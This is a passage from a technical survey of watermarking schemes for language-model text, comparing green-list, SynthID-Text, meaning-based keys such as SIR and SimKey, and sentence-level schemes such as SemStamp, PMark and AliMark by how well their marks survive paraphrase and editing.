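Unigram, a scheme by Zhao and colleagues, splits the vocabulary into green and red words once and uses that split at every position in every text, regardless of context. Reordering the words therefore doesn't change the number of green words, and replacing a word affects only that word's contribution to the count.

*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested Unigram and SynthID-Text on the same 100 prompts. The paper's average scores can be used to calculate how much of each mark's score above the level of unmarked text remained after an edit. Swapping words around left about 87% for Unigram and 18% for SynthID-Text. Replacing up to 30% of words with synonyms left about 67% and 15%, respectively.

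The synonym figures are close to the table's 70% and 17%, but this is partly luck, because the 30% was an upper limit. The model is less accurate for deletions. It predicted that removing up to a tenth of the words would leave SynthID-Text with about two thirds of its surplus, but only a fifth remained. The fixed list clearly does better in all three tests.

The most damaging paraphraser Ng and colleagues tried lowered Unigram's average z-score from 8.43 to 0.93. They report that it removed the mark in 23% of cases, but they counted a mark as removed only if the z-score fell below zero. The highest score among the paraphrased texts was 3.54, so a detector using the usual threshold of 4 would have missed all of them. The paraphrases also lost some meaning, with an automatic measure of similarity to the original falling by about 13%.

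The fixed list is much harder to keep secret than a changing one. The model favours the same green words in every text, so anyone who collects enough output and compares its word counts with those of ordinary text can sort the common words into green and red without the key. They can then edit the mark out of a text or forge it in one of their own. The fixed list also permanently skews the model's vocabulary. If "grey" is red, the model avoids it in every answer rather than only in some, as it would with a changing list.

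False alarms are also harder to control with a fixed list. When the list changes, a writer's favourite words are sometimes green and sometimes red, so the effect mostly averages out. When the list is fixed, a text about cricket repeats the same cricket words, and nearly all of them may have the same colour. By the formula, the scores of unmarked texts should have a standard deviation of 1, but Ng and colleagues measured 1.39. One unmarked text scored −6.93, and the formula predicts a score that low in fewer than one text in a hundred billion. A low score doesn't cause a false alarm, but with a key that swapped the two lists, the same text would have scored +6.93 and looked unmistakably marked.

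The long random list used by Kuditipudi and colleagues removes the need for context words or permanently favoured words, and the detector can realign the text with the list after insertions and deletions. On two base models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, it reliably detected marked text from 35 tokens at a 1% false-positive rate, even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. Random edits differ from paraphrase, though, and base models write with more entropy than chatbots. On Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, responses had a median length of around 100 tokens, and the detector identified only about a quarter of them. The mark was also less robust to some automated paraphrasing on Alpaca-7B.

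### The findings of 2023

Early tests against paraphrase were fairly encouraging. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that many later studies have used. They trained it on different English translations of the same foreign novels, since two translators' versions of a paragraph are paraphrases of each other. One setting controls how much the wording changes, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 20 means roughly a fifth of the words, and another controls reordering.

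They applied it once to each green-list text of 300 tokens from the model GPT2-XL. With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the detection rate fell as follows:

| DIPPER setting | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 100% |
| 20 for wording | 97% |
| 40 for wording | 86% |
| 60 for wording | 69% |
| 60 for wording, 60 for order | 57% |

Even at the strongest setting, 94% of texts kept their meaning according to an automatic similarity measure. Paraphrasing could thus hide over two fifths of the texts with little apparent change in meaning, but the detector still found most of them.

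Kirchenbauer and colleagues studied longer texts and mostly reported a different measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Paraphrase by GPT-3.5 or DIPPER lowered the AUC from above 0.999 to between roughly 0.85 and 0.95 at 200 tokens, but the AUC for paraphrased text was above 0.9 by 600 tokens.

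If marked and unmarked scores both follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 detects only about 30% of marked text at a 1% false-positive rate. Because a high AUC can accompany such a low detection rate, Krishna and colleagues recommend reporting detection at a fixed low false-positive rate.

In the best-known study from that year, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students to reword watermarked answers to remove the mark while keeping the meaning and length, and offered prizes for the best attempts. The students weakened the mark more than either machine paraphraser did, but the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

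The paraphrasers tried hard to remove the mark, and the test used a much stricter false-positive rate than most studies do. But the mark was also unusually strong. The model, Vicuna, had too little entropy for the usual setting to give a strong enough signal, so the experimenters raised δ to 4, which multiplies the odds of green words by about 55. At that setting, a wrong word with a 1% probability could rise to 36%, compared with 7% at δ = 2. No company could accept that in program code. The study shows that people leave many traces of the original wording when they paraphrase, but it does not show that a mark mild enough for everyday use would still be detectable after 800 tokens.

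### SynthID-Text and SynGuard

More recent tests, which used newer schemes or better paraphrasers, had worse results. Guo and colleagues had Llama-3-8B reword texts from OPT-1.3B. The AUC of the green-list scheme fell from 0.95 to 0.80, which under the bell-curve assumption means about 13% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The most robust of the four schemes fell from 0.97 to 0.87. The scheme whose key depends on the meaning of the preceding text fell furthest, from 0.99 to 0.64, although its designers meant it to resist paraphrase.

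SynthID-Text should be vulnerable to paraphrase because of its four-word context. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, tested it on 200 marked and 200 unmarked texts of 200 tokens each. Before any rewording, the detector separated the two groups perfectly. After paraphrasing with DIPPER at settings that are mild on its scale (10 for wording and 5 for order), the detector found 89.5% of the marked texts but also flagged 23% of the unmarked ones.

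The threshold was chosen to give the best F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are marked. Despite the F1 of 0.84, a university that used this threshold would accuse nearly a quarter of its honest students. The detection rate would have been lower at a 1% false-positive rate, but these figures don't show by how much.

Another of their results seems to contradict the arithmetic above. After software had nominally replaced 70% of the words with synonyms, the detector still found 82% of marked texts, with 3.5% false positives. If a random 30% of the words had remained, a word and its four-word context would have survived together at about one position in 400, too few for detection. Many words probably never changed, because the software hid each word and filled the gap with a language model's best guess, which would often have been the original word.

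Han and colleagues propose SynGuard, a modification of SynthID-Text that adds a second adjustment to the logits, computed from the meaning of the preceding text. The detector combines the evidence from both marks. Under the same paraphrase, it found 90% of marked texts with 5% false positives, and the F1 rose to 0.92, mostly because there were fewer false positives. In their analysis, thorough rewording reduces the SynthID-Text part of the score to chance level, so the remaining signal comes from the part based on meaning.

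SynGuard roughly doubled the running time and gave slightly higher perplexity than SynthID-Text alone. Its added logit bias also generally means that the scheme is no longer distortion-free, and perplexity does not measure that loss.

### Messages that do not survive

All these detectors only indicate whether a text is watermarked. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a user number or a date, which the detector reads bit by bit. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues compared six earlier multi-bit schemes with two versions of their own in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). They embedded 32 bits in answers of 250–350 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B, then edited the answers or had GPT-5-mini paraphrase them.

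The comparison is unusually fair because it holds quality constant. A scheme that alters word choice more strongly will look more robust, so Gloaguen and colleagues set limits on perplexity and took each scheme's best result within each limit. Unmarked text had a perplexity of 3.15, and the limits ranged from 4 to 12.

Allowing a greater loss of quality helped marks survive word edits. After synonyms replaced 20% of the words, the best scheme recovered 72% of the bits under the strictest limit on quality loss and 90% under the loosest, where guessing would give 50%. After GPT-5-mini paraphrased the text, no scheme recovered more than about 52% under any limit. The chance of reading a given bit both correctly and with confidence was then under 1%, no better than the rate of false alarms.

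A message is harder to preserve than a yes-or-no mark because 32 bits have to share the same 300 tokens. If each token is assigned to one bit, as in the earlier scheme MPAC, each bit gets about nine tokens, and its z-score is √32, or 5.7, times smaller than the whole text's. MPAC recovered at most 52.4% of the bits after paraphrase, which corresponds to a z of about 0.06 per bit, or about 0.34 if all the tokens had been used for a single yes-or-no test. At that strength, the detector would need about 40,000 tokens to reach a z of 4, so a yes-or-no version of MPAC would almost certainly have failed too.

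Better paraphrasers explain only part of the difference from 2023. The newer tests used texts shorter than the 600–800 tokens behind the earlier optimism, and the schemes hash more context, usually the last three tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute most of the loss under word edits to changes to this context.

Kim and colleagues' results support this explanation, since their multi-bit scheme uses a fixed split of the vocabulary. The scheme also uses an error-correcting code, which can recover a message when some of its bits are wrong. It still detected 57–60% of 500-token texts after DIPPER paraphrased them and 75–81% after a different paraphraser did, with under 1% false positives. These tests did not include a paraphraser as capable as GPT-5-mini.

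The scheme has serious drawbacks. At most positions it adjusts the logits until the favoured half of the vocabulary has a 90% chance of supplying the next word, and it skips those where few words are likely. Perplexity rises, although two measures of similarity to reference texts barely change. The detector also needs access to the model to identify the skipped positions. Gloaguen and colleagues point to a different remedy for broken context, which is to compute the seed from the meaning of the preceding words, so that replacing one with a synonym need not change the seed.

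## Keys that depend on the meaning of the preceding text

According to *SAMark* (2026), most existing schemes are fragile under paraphrase because their lists depend on the exact preceding words. Lists that depend on the meaning of those words should stay nearly unchanged when the text is paraphrased.

### How SIR makes a list

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) proposed SIR, a watermark whose key depends on the meaning of the preceding text, in *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models*.

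1. A separate network, a variant of the language model BERT, turns the text so far into an embedding.
2. A small trained network turns the embedding into 1,000 scores, and a fixed random table links every token in the vocabulary to one of them.
3. A steep function pushes nearly every score to +1 or −1.
4. The software multiplies the scores by δ, adds them to the logits and draws the token as usual.

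Tokens scored +1 are in effect green, and those scored −1 are red. Meaning changes little from one token to the next, so the software recomputes the list only every five to ten tokens.

An ordinary hash would not work for the second step because it gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the small network on embeddings of Wikipedia text, with two aims.

The first is that similar contexts should get similar lists. Let c be the cosine between two context embeddings and c̄ the average cosine over all pairs. Training pushes the cosine between the two lists of scores towards

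tanh(20(c − c̄))

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The average cosine was about 0.45. Two contexts with that similarity have a target of 0, which means that their lists agree on half the tokens, as two random lists would. At a cosine of 0.5 the target is 0.76 and the lists should agree on 88% of tokens. At 0.6 they should agree on more than 99%. The network can only approximate these targets, but contexts with a cosine above 0.8 did get very similar lists.

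The second aim is balance. The scores in each list should sum to about zero, so that half the vocabulary is green. Each token's scores should also sum to about zero across contexts, so that the model does not permanently favour any word. All scores should be about the same size, because one very large score could force an unsuitable word into the text.

The detector recomputes the lists and averages the tokens' scores, which should give about zero for unmarked text. This test has a weaker basis than the original green-list test because the split depends on a trained network and on what the text is about, rather than being purely random. Liu and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee an average of zero, for instance on text unlike the training material. So someone has to set the threshold using samples of unmarked text, as with a style detector.

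### The right list and the wrong word

SIR can keep the same green list after a paraphrase, but the signal is still in the choice of words. Suppose the model wrote "The committee postponed the vote", and at the last position "vote" was green and "decision" was red. The table compares a scheme that hashes the preceding four words with one that uses their meaning.

| Edited text | Hash of the last four words | Meaning of the preceding text |
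|---|---|---|
| The panel put off the vote | wrong list, so "vote" is green only by chance | right list, and "vote" is green |
| The committee postponed the decision | right list, but "decision" is red | right list, but "decision" is red |
| The panel put off the decision | wrong list and a new word | right list, but "decision" is red |

The meaning-based list helps only in the first row. In the other two rows, the model's word has been replaced by one that is green no more often than expected by chance.

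The same reasoning limits what any such key can do for a whole text. If an editor keeps a random half of the words in the earlier 200-token example, the z-score falls from 4.2 to 0.1 with a four-word hash, because both the word and its list survive at only 3% of positions. With a one-word hash, it falls to 1.1. If a meaning-based key recovers the list at 90% of positions, the detector can still use 45% of them, and z is 1.9. Even if the key always recovered the list, z would be only 2.1, the same as for a fixed list. To do better, a scheme has to give synonyms the same colour, as X-SIR and DEW try to do for translation.

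*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) separates the two effects by switching off parts of its own scheme. When the favoured words depended on the exact preceding tokens, the detector found 20% of texts after GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased them, at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. Making the favoured words depend on the meaning of those tokens instead raised detection to 57%. After translation into German, the same change raised detection only from 0.9% to 4.3%. The multilingual embedding network could still capture much of the context's meaning, but the translator had replaced nearly all the words.

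### Detection after paraphrase

Liu and colleagues tested SIR on 200-token texts generated by LLaMA-7B. After GPT-3.5 had reworded the texts, the detector caught 74% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. The detection rate was 59% with a fixed list, 54% with a list computed from one preceding token, and 23% with a list computed from three.

SIR's lead over the fixed list is surprising, since changes in context don't affect a fixed list. Liu and colleagues call the fixed list the upper bound for schemes of this type. At a 10% false-positive rate, its detection rate was slightly higher than SIR's, at 89% against 87%. A likely explanation for SIR's lead is that the scores of unmarked texts vary more under a fixed list, as Ng and colleagues found, so a strict limit on false positives requires a higher threshold. Chance may also have contributed, since SIR's detection rate was 77% after DIPPER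 had changed the wording but 88% after it had also reordered the text, which should have made detection harder.

Two independent tests from 2026 compared SIR with an ordinary green list, again at a nominal 1% false-positive rate. Schäfer and colleagues ran one, and Sun, Zhao and colleagues ran the other, using continuations of web text, in *Beyond Semantic Narrowing*.

| Test | Paraphraser | Ordinary green list | SIR |
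|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 63% |
| Sun and colleagues, Mistral-7B | DIPPER | 43% | 44% |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | DIPPER | 6% | 41% |

SIR clearly helped in two of the three cases and made almost no difference in the third. It performed about equally well on Mistral and Qwen, while the ordinary list nearly failed on Qwen. In a test by Guo and colleagues, a scheme keyed to the preceding meaning lost more than competing schemes. Together, these results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the model and the paraphraser. Even in the best of these tests, more than a third of the paraphrased texts went undetected.

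### The cost in quality and computing

SIR raises perplexity about as much as an ordinary green list does. In the test on Mistral, unmarked text had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 8.0 for green-list text and 8.4 for SIR text. Schäfer and colleagues measured 10.5 for the green list and 9.8 for SIR. Liu and colleagues also tested a small translation model, because translation allows less freedom in wording. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations, fell from 37.9 to 36.8 for French to English.

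Direct comparison of texts was less favourable to SIR. Schäfer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each marked continuation with an unmarked one from the same model, showing each pair in both orders. The share of comparisons that the marked text won minus the share it lost was −26 percentage points for SIR, the worst of the eleven schemes tested, compared with −11 for the green list and about 0 for SynthID-Text.

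The difference may arise because SIR favours the same half of the vocabulary over long stretches, so its effect on the text averages out more slowly. A judge may notice the resulting monotony even if it does not raise perplexity, since repetitive text is easy to predict. A stronger push does not explain the difference, because SIR and the green list both multiplied the odds of green tokens by exp(2). The green list did so with δ = 2, while SIR needed only δ = 1 because it raises green logits by δ and lowers red ones by δ.

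A scheme that uses the meaning of the context can avoid large losses on this measure. The Adaptive Text Watermark (ATW) also computes its adjustments from an embedding of the preceding text, but it makes none where there is little choice of words. In the same test, its detector found 65% of the paraphrased texts and its preference score was only −5. But its perplexity was the highest of all, at 11.1, and its detector took six seconds per text.

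SIR itself needs less computing. Schäfer and colleagues needed 7.2 seconds to generate 200 tokens with SIR, compared with 3.8 seconds with a green list or no watermark. Detection took 0.28 seconds instead of 0.04. Much of the delay is avoidable, because the embedding network can run at the same time as the main model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SIR made LLaMA-7B 36% slower when the two ran in turn and 3% slower when they ran in parallel. The relative slowdown should also shrink as the main model gets larger, so computing demands are unlikely to stop a company from using such a scheme.

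### SimKey

SIR needs a specially trained network and works by changing the logits. *SimKey* (Kodama, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) needs no such training and can be added to existing watermarks. The paper divides a watermark into a key module, which supplies a pseudorandom number at each step, and a mark module, which uses that number to choose a token. SimKey replaces only the key module.

The software uses locality-sensitive hashing, which often gives similar inputs the same output. It embeds the last eight tokens and uses a secret number to generate four random directions. For each direction it records one bit, which is 1 if the embedding points to the same side as that direction and 0 if it points to the opposite side. An ordinary hash then combines the four bits with the secret number to give the key.

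Two embeddings get different bits only if the boundary between the two sides passes between them. If the angle between them is θ, this happens for a share θ/180° of all random directions. All b bits therefore agree with probability

(1 − θ/180°)^b

The table shows what this means for four bits, the number that Kodama and colleagues used, and for sixteen.

| Cosine between the contexts | Angle | Same key with 4 bits | Same key with 16 bits |
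|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | 65% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 54% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 90° | 6% | 0.002% |

In SimKey, even a paraphrased context with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original gets a different key almost half the time. SIR is less sensitive to paraphrase, because a small change in the embedding flips the colour of only a few tokens, whereas one changed bit in SimKey gives an entirely new key.

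If the meaning stayed the same for a while, SimKey would keep producing the same key, and the model would keep favouring the same words. To reduce this, the software picks one of four independent sets of directions at random for each token. The detector has no record of the choice, so it tries all four sets and keeps the best match. This makes chance matches more common in unmarked text, which the detector has to allow for. Keeping the best of four matches also rules out an ordinary green list as the mark module. If each green list contains half the vocabulary, an unmarked token is on at least one of the four lists 15 times out of 16.

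Kodama and colleagues combined SimKey with Aaronson's rule, with SynthID-Text and with WaterMax, which writes several candidate passages and keeps the one with the strongest mark. They tried several kinds of editing, and the table covers two that roughly preserve meaning. One was back-translation, in which software translated the texts into French and back into English. In the other, BERT replaced 30 tokens with plausible alternatives. These are the detection rates with false positives held to 1%:

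| Mark module | Back-translation, ordinary hash | Back-translation, SimKey | 30 tokens replaced, ordinary hash | 30 tokens replaced, SimKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's rule | 11% | 50% | 6% | 33% |
| SynthID-Text | 63% | 69% | 29% | 80% |
| WaterMax | 1% | 30% | 1% | 38% |

SimKey did better in every case, and perplexity was about the same as with the ordinary hash. But the comparison favored SimKey because the ordinary hash also used eight tokens of context, so the detector could read a position only if nine tokens in a row survived. Google's version uses four tokens of context, and an ordinary hash with one or two would have been much harder to beat. The experiment was also small. The back-translation test used 80 marked and 120 unmarked texts, so the 1% threshold depended on roughly the single highest-scoring unmarked text.

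Replacing 30 tokens with random, unrelated ones lowered SimKey's detection rates to between 4% and 14%. Kodama and colleagues welcome this, because they want the watermark to disappear if someone inserts harmful material into a marked text and tries to pass it off as the model's.

Kodama and colleagues also acknowledge that a synonym can destroy the evidence at its position even when the detector recovers the right key. Back-translation is a fairly gentle test of this, since names, punctuation and many ordinary words return to their original form. To preserve the evidence when synonyms are substituted, they suggest making the mark module favour related words together, but expect this to conflict with distortion-freeness. In *PASA*, Ai and He (2026) try to achieve both robustness to synonyms and distortion-freeness by marking clusters of tokens with similar meanings.

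### Sharing a list between contexts

A meaning-based key survives paraphrase because many different contexts lead to the same list. The more contexts share a list, the more rewording the watermark can survive. But each list is then used more often, which makes the pattern easier for an outsider to learn and the text more repetitive. The fixed list is the extreme case, where all contexts share one list.

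Liu and colleagues tested secrecy by counting 181 common words in 2,000 marked texts and guessing that a word was green if it was more frequent than in natural writing. This worked well against a fixed list, but SIR resisted it almost as well as a list computed from three preceding tokens. The guesses improved somewhat when all the texts were about one narrow subject, such as animals. SIR balances its preferences only across subjects, so within one subject it behaves more like a fixed list. An attacker who knew how SIR worked could go further by grouping the contexts with an embedding network instead of relying on ready-made subject labels.

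The share of two-word sequences that repeated followed the same order, at 14% with the fixed list, 11% with SIR, 9% with a list computed from one preceding token and 7% with a list computed from three.

SimKey has only 64 keys, because it uses four sets of directions and four bits, which have 16 possible patterns. An answer of 200 tokens therefore has to reuse some keys. Reused keys link choices that an unmarked model would make independently, so the scheme is not distortion-free for a whole response, even with Aaronson's rule as the mark module. SynthID-Text's repair, which leaves a token unmarked when its context recurs, would help little here, because using each key only once would mark at most 64 of the 200 tokens. Sixteen bits would give over 260,000 keys, but a context with a cosine of 0.9 to the original would then get the right key only 8% of the time.

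### Steering the model's activations

A company could also put the mark in the overall character of the text instead of in individual words. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as formality. Adding a small amount of the formality direction while the model writes makes the text more formal, which is called steering. The company could steer along a secret direction and later run a suspect text through the same model to look for traces of it. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning and tone, it might keep the traces too.

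*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, October 2026) reported that this did not work well. Pletenev steered two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, towards formality, positive sentiment or complexity, or along a random direction as a control. For detection, Pletenev trained a classifier on the activations of steered and unsteered texts, and compared this method with a green-list watermark detected by its usual z-test.

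Strong steering is easy to detect but ruins the text, so a fair comparison holds fluency equal. Pletenev considered only settings that changed perplexity by no more than about 15%. On Llama, after a sentence-by-sentence paraphrase, the green list had an AUC of 0.81 and the best steering direction 0.65. After DIPPER, the figures were 0.65 and 0.59. On Qwen, both AUCs fell below 0.6 after DIPPER, with no reliable difference between them. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a detector with an AUC of 0.65 finds about 4% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

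The random-direction control suggests why steering failed. Within the fluency limit on Llama, it reached an AUC of 0.61, about the same as the meaningful directions. The trace was also equally visible in every layer, rather than strongest in the layer Pletenev steered. The classifier therefore seems to have detected a general disturbance of the text, largely unrelated to any particular meaning.

In one apparent exception, a setting on Qwen with an AUC of 0.98 and a perplexity only 15% above normal, one completion in ten had collapsed into a loop such as "singular and singularly singular". Perplexity did not reveal this because endless repetition is easy to predict. Pletenev excluded this setting and any other in which more than 5% of completions were empty or highly repetitive.

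The result covers only models with up to about two billion parameters, steered at one layer. Pletenev also did not compare steering with SemStamp or other schemes that mark the meaning of whole sentences. Larger models and other steering directions may do better, and Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) had some success with both in *SLAM*. They steered Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters towards grammatical structures such as the passive voice. Their method detected every unedited watermarked text at a false-positive rate of about 2.3%, and an automatic quality score fell by less than 2 points, compared with 7 to 12 for green-list schemes. Replacing or deleting words did not affect detection. Paraphrasing with DIPPER, which can restructure sentences, cut the detection rate to 12% on the smaller model and 10% on the larger one, compared with 56% and 64% for an ordinary green list.

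## Marks carried by the meaning of whole sentences

If a detector gave every wording of the same content the same score, no paraphrase that kept the content could remove the mark. But the score would then depend only on content, so a company could make its model's texts detectable only by changing their content.

The size of that change follows from the detector's error rates. For a given key, a meaning is flagged if the detector accepts the texts that express it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the unmarked model expresses flagged meanings about 1% of the time. To reach a detection rate of 95%, the marked model has to express them 95% of the time. A word-level mark needs an equally large shift, but the whole shift can be between different wordings of the same answer.

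The shift need not make the text worse. A "meaning" here includes every detail that a faithful paraphrase would keep, and most open-ended requests leave many details to the model. Asked to describe a trip to the coast, the model could write about the harbour instead of the beach, and the answer would be just as good. But a request to translate "Der Zug fährt um neun Uhr ab" has only one correct meaning, even though "The train leaves at nine" and "The train departs at nine o'clock" are both acceptable. The detector therefore has to give the same result for every correct translation, whoever wrote it. The company could make its own translation stand out only by introducing a serious error, such as the wrong departure time.

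This argument alone does not rule out a distortion-free scheme, because such a scheme only has to match the unmarked model on average over keys, and the argument applies to each key separately. Suppose the unmarked model describes the harbour half the time and the beach half the time. Under one key, the marked model always describes the harbour, and under another it always describes the beach. If the two keys are equally likely, each subject still comes up half the time on average. But a company uses one key, so all its users would read about the same subject.

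Existing schemes only approximate the ideal detector. They compare embeddings, which mostly reflect meaning but also some wording and style. A paraphrase can therefore still weaken the mark, and the model has slightly more options than it would if only meaning counted.

### SemStamp

Most later schemes build on the one in *SemStamp* (2023), which applies the green-list idea to sentences instead of tokens:

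1. The company divides the embedding space into regions with random planes through the origin, the kind of locality-sensitive hashing that SimKey also uses. Three planes give eight regions.
2. The key and the region of the preceding sentence determine which regions are valid for the next sentence, typically two of the eight.
3. The model writes a candidate sentence, and a separate network computes its embedding. If the embedding lies in a valid region and not too close to the edge, the software keeps the sentence. Otherwise the model writes another candidate, up to a fixed limit.
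4. The detector splits a suspect text into sentences, works out the valid regions for each one from the sentence before it, and counts the sentences that fall in them.

The embedding network gets extra training on pairs of paraphrases, so that rewording a sentence moves its embedding as little as possible.

If a quarter of the regions are valid and each candidate sentence has a one-in-four chance of falling in one, the model must generate about four candidates for each sentence it keeps. In an unmarked text of 20 sentences, about 5 fall in valid regions by chance, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 1.94. A marked text with all 20 in valid regions has a z-score of 15/1.94, or about 7.7. If 14 are still in valid regions after a paraphrase, the z-score is 9/1.94, or about 4.6, which is above the usual threshold of 4.

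For 14 sentences to remain valid, the paraphrase has to keep nearly four fifths of the sentences in their original regions. Each sentence determines which regions are valid for the next, so a sentence is certain to remain valid only if both it and its predecessor stay in their regions. If only half the sentences stay in their regions, about 8 of the 20 are valid and z drops to about 1.6. The watermark is harder to detect in short texts. A 200-token answer has only about ten sentences, so z starts at 5.5 and falls to 3.3 when seven are valid.

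Resampling also takes more work than the simple calculation suggests, because candidates for the same sentence tend to fall in the same few regions. If the key rules out one candidate, it often rules out the next. *SemStamp* reports that generation was 5.3 times slower without the safety margin at the edges of the regions and 20.9 times slower with it.

### Clusters instead of random planes

Sentences about one subject lie close together in embedding space, and a random plane may cut through the middle of them. Many sentences then lie near a boundary, and a slight rewording can move them across it. *k-SemStamp* (2024) replaces the planes with clusters. The company takes sample texts from the intended subject area, uses the k-means algorithm to find the centres of the natural groups of sentences, and assigns each new sentence to the nearest centre. The boundaries then tend to run between the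 groups.

*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026) found k-SemStamp more efficient than SemStamp and more resistant to paraphrase in a test on news text. With Llama-3.1-8B, k-SemStamp needed 4.9 candidates per sentence and SemStamp 8.8. An AI judge rated the quality of their texts almost equally, at 80.6% and 80.4%. At a 5% false-positive rate, paraphrasers that work sentence by sentence hid the mark from the detector while keeping at least 90% of the content in 5% of k-SemStamp's documents and 12% of SemStamp's. DIPPER, which rewrites whole passages, did so in 30% of k-SemStamp's documents and 40% of SemStamp's.

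k-SemStamp did worse in other tests. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) generated texts with OPT-1.3B and paraphrased them sentence by sentence with Pegasus. On web news, at a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate was 2% for k-SemStamp and 47% for SemStamp. Very high scores on some human texts contributed to k-SemStamp's low rate, since only 23% of its web news texts were detected even before paraphrasing. On book summaries, the two schemes had similar detection rates of 61% and 66%.

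The disagreement probably comes from differences in how well the clusters and the embedding network fit the subject. *k-SemStamp* reports a drop in robustness when the network's training texts come from a different domain, although the scheme still beat the green list and SIR. The scheme would be awkward to use in a general chatbot, which may have to write about anything.

### PMark and the median

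Schemes with fixed regions are not distortion-free, even on average over keys. Suppose there are four regions, one of them valid, and the model's next sentence would fall in region A 70% of the time and in each of the others 10%. The key picks the valid region at random, and the software resamples until a sentence lands there. Averaged over keys, each region comes up 25% of the time, so the most natural kind of sentence becomes much rarer and the three unlikely kinds become two and a half times as common. Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *PMARK* that such a scheme is distortion-free only if all regions are equally likely before watermarking, which random planes cannot ensure.

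PMark sets the boundary using the candidate sentences themselves. The model writes 64 candidates for the next sentence, and the software measures how closely each embedding points along a secret direction. It splits the candidates at the median into an upper and a lower half, uses a key bit to pick one half, and selects a candidate from that half at random. Since either half is equally likely to be picked, each candidate has a 1/2 chance of being in the chosen half and then a 1/32 chance of being selected. Its overall chance is 1/64, the same as if the software had picked one of the 64 blindly.

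The software repeats the split along four perpendicular directions, leaving 32, 16, 8 and finally 4 candidates, and picks one of those at random. The probabilities remain even, and each sentence now carries four pieces of evidence instead of one. The maximum z for ten sentences rises from 3.2 with one split per sentence to 6.3 with four.

PMark also illustrates the argument about single keys. Its key bits depend on the position of the sentence, so the first sentence of every answer to a given prompt comes from the same sixteenth of the model's range. The distribution averaged over all keys is unchanged, but users of a company with one key would notice less variety when they regenerated an answer.

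Another drawback is that the detector has to find the medians again, which requires the original prompt and 64 new candidates from the model for each sentence. Huo and colleagues offer an "offline" version that assumes a median of zero. It needs neither the prompt nor the model, but it lacks the guarantee.

In Huo and colleagues' tests on web news, the full version kept detection rates of 93–98% at a 1% false-positive rate after paraphrase by Pegasus, Parrot (a similar tool) and GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, OPT-1.3B, and found rates of 79% after Pegasus, 89% after Parrot and only 26% after GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 figures probably differ so much because Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite whole texts, while Huo and colleagues list it among their sentence-level attacks.

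### Split, merged and reordered sentences

Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts and found that most of the paraphrases had a different number of sentences from the originals. Such changes can disrupt detection beyond the altered sentence. If a paraphraser splits one SemStamp sentence in two, the detector tests two fragments that the software never selected, then tests the following sentence against regions determined by the wrong preceding sentence. In PMark, a split near the beginning moves every later sentence to a new position, so the detector checks it against the wrong key bits.

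Li and colleagues' scheme, AliMark, tries to undo the changes. Its key is a long sequence of bits divided into blocks of eight, one block for each sentence. The software turns each candidate sentence into eight bits by checking which way its embedding points along eight secret directions, then picks the candidate whose bits best match the current block. A random candidate matches all eight bits about once in 256 tries, so with 64 candidates the software usually has to accept a partial match.

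The detector then lines up the text's blocks with the key's blocks, much as a spelling checker compares a mistyped word with a dictionary entry. The penalty is eight points for each skipped block and one point for each bit that differs between paired blocks. The detector also tries merging each pair of neighbouring sentences and cutting each sentence at its midpoint, then reports the highest z-score. It makes only one merge or cut at a time, so it cannot repair a text in which the paraphraser has changed several sentences.

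On OPT-1.3B, at a 1% false-positive rate, whole-text rewriting left far more of AliMark's texts detectable than of its competitors':

| Scheme | Web news: Pegasus | Web news: DIPPER | Web news: GPT-3.5 | Book summaries: Pegasus | Book summaries: DIPPER | Book summaries: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 47% | 15% | 13% | 66% | 20% | 17% |
| PMark | 79% | 29% | 26% | 83% | 27% | 29% |
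| AliMark | 70% | 37% | 36% | 94% | 56% | 60% |

Li and colleagues found that AliMark's texts had similar perplexity to unmarked ones. On book summaries rewritten by GPT-3.5, increasing the number of candidates per sentence from 8 to 64 raised the detection rate from 30% to 67%, at a 5% false positive rate.

SAMark removes the dependence on sentence order. Before each answer, the software draws a random pattern of signs, such as "positive along the first secret direction, negative along the second", and every sentence in the answer has to fit it. Among the sentences that fit, it favours those far from the boundary between positive and negative. The detector isn't given the pattern, so it takes a majority vote of the sentences along each direction and then measures how strongly they agree. Reordering the sentences doesn't change the vote or the score.

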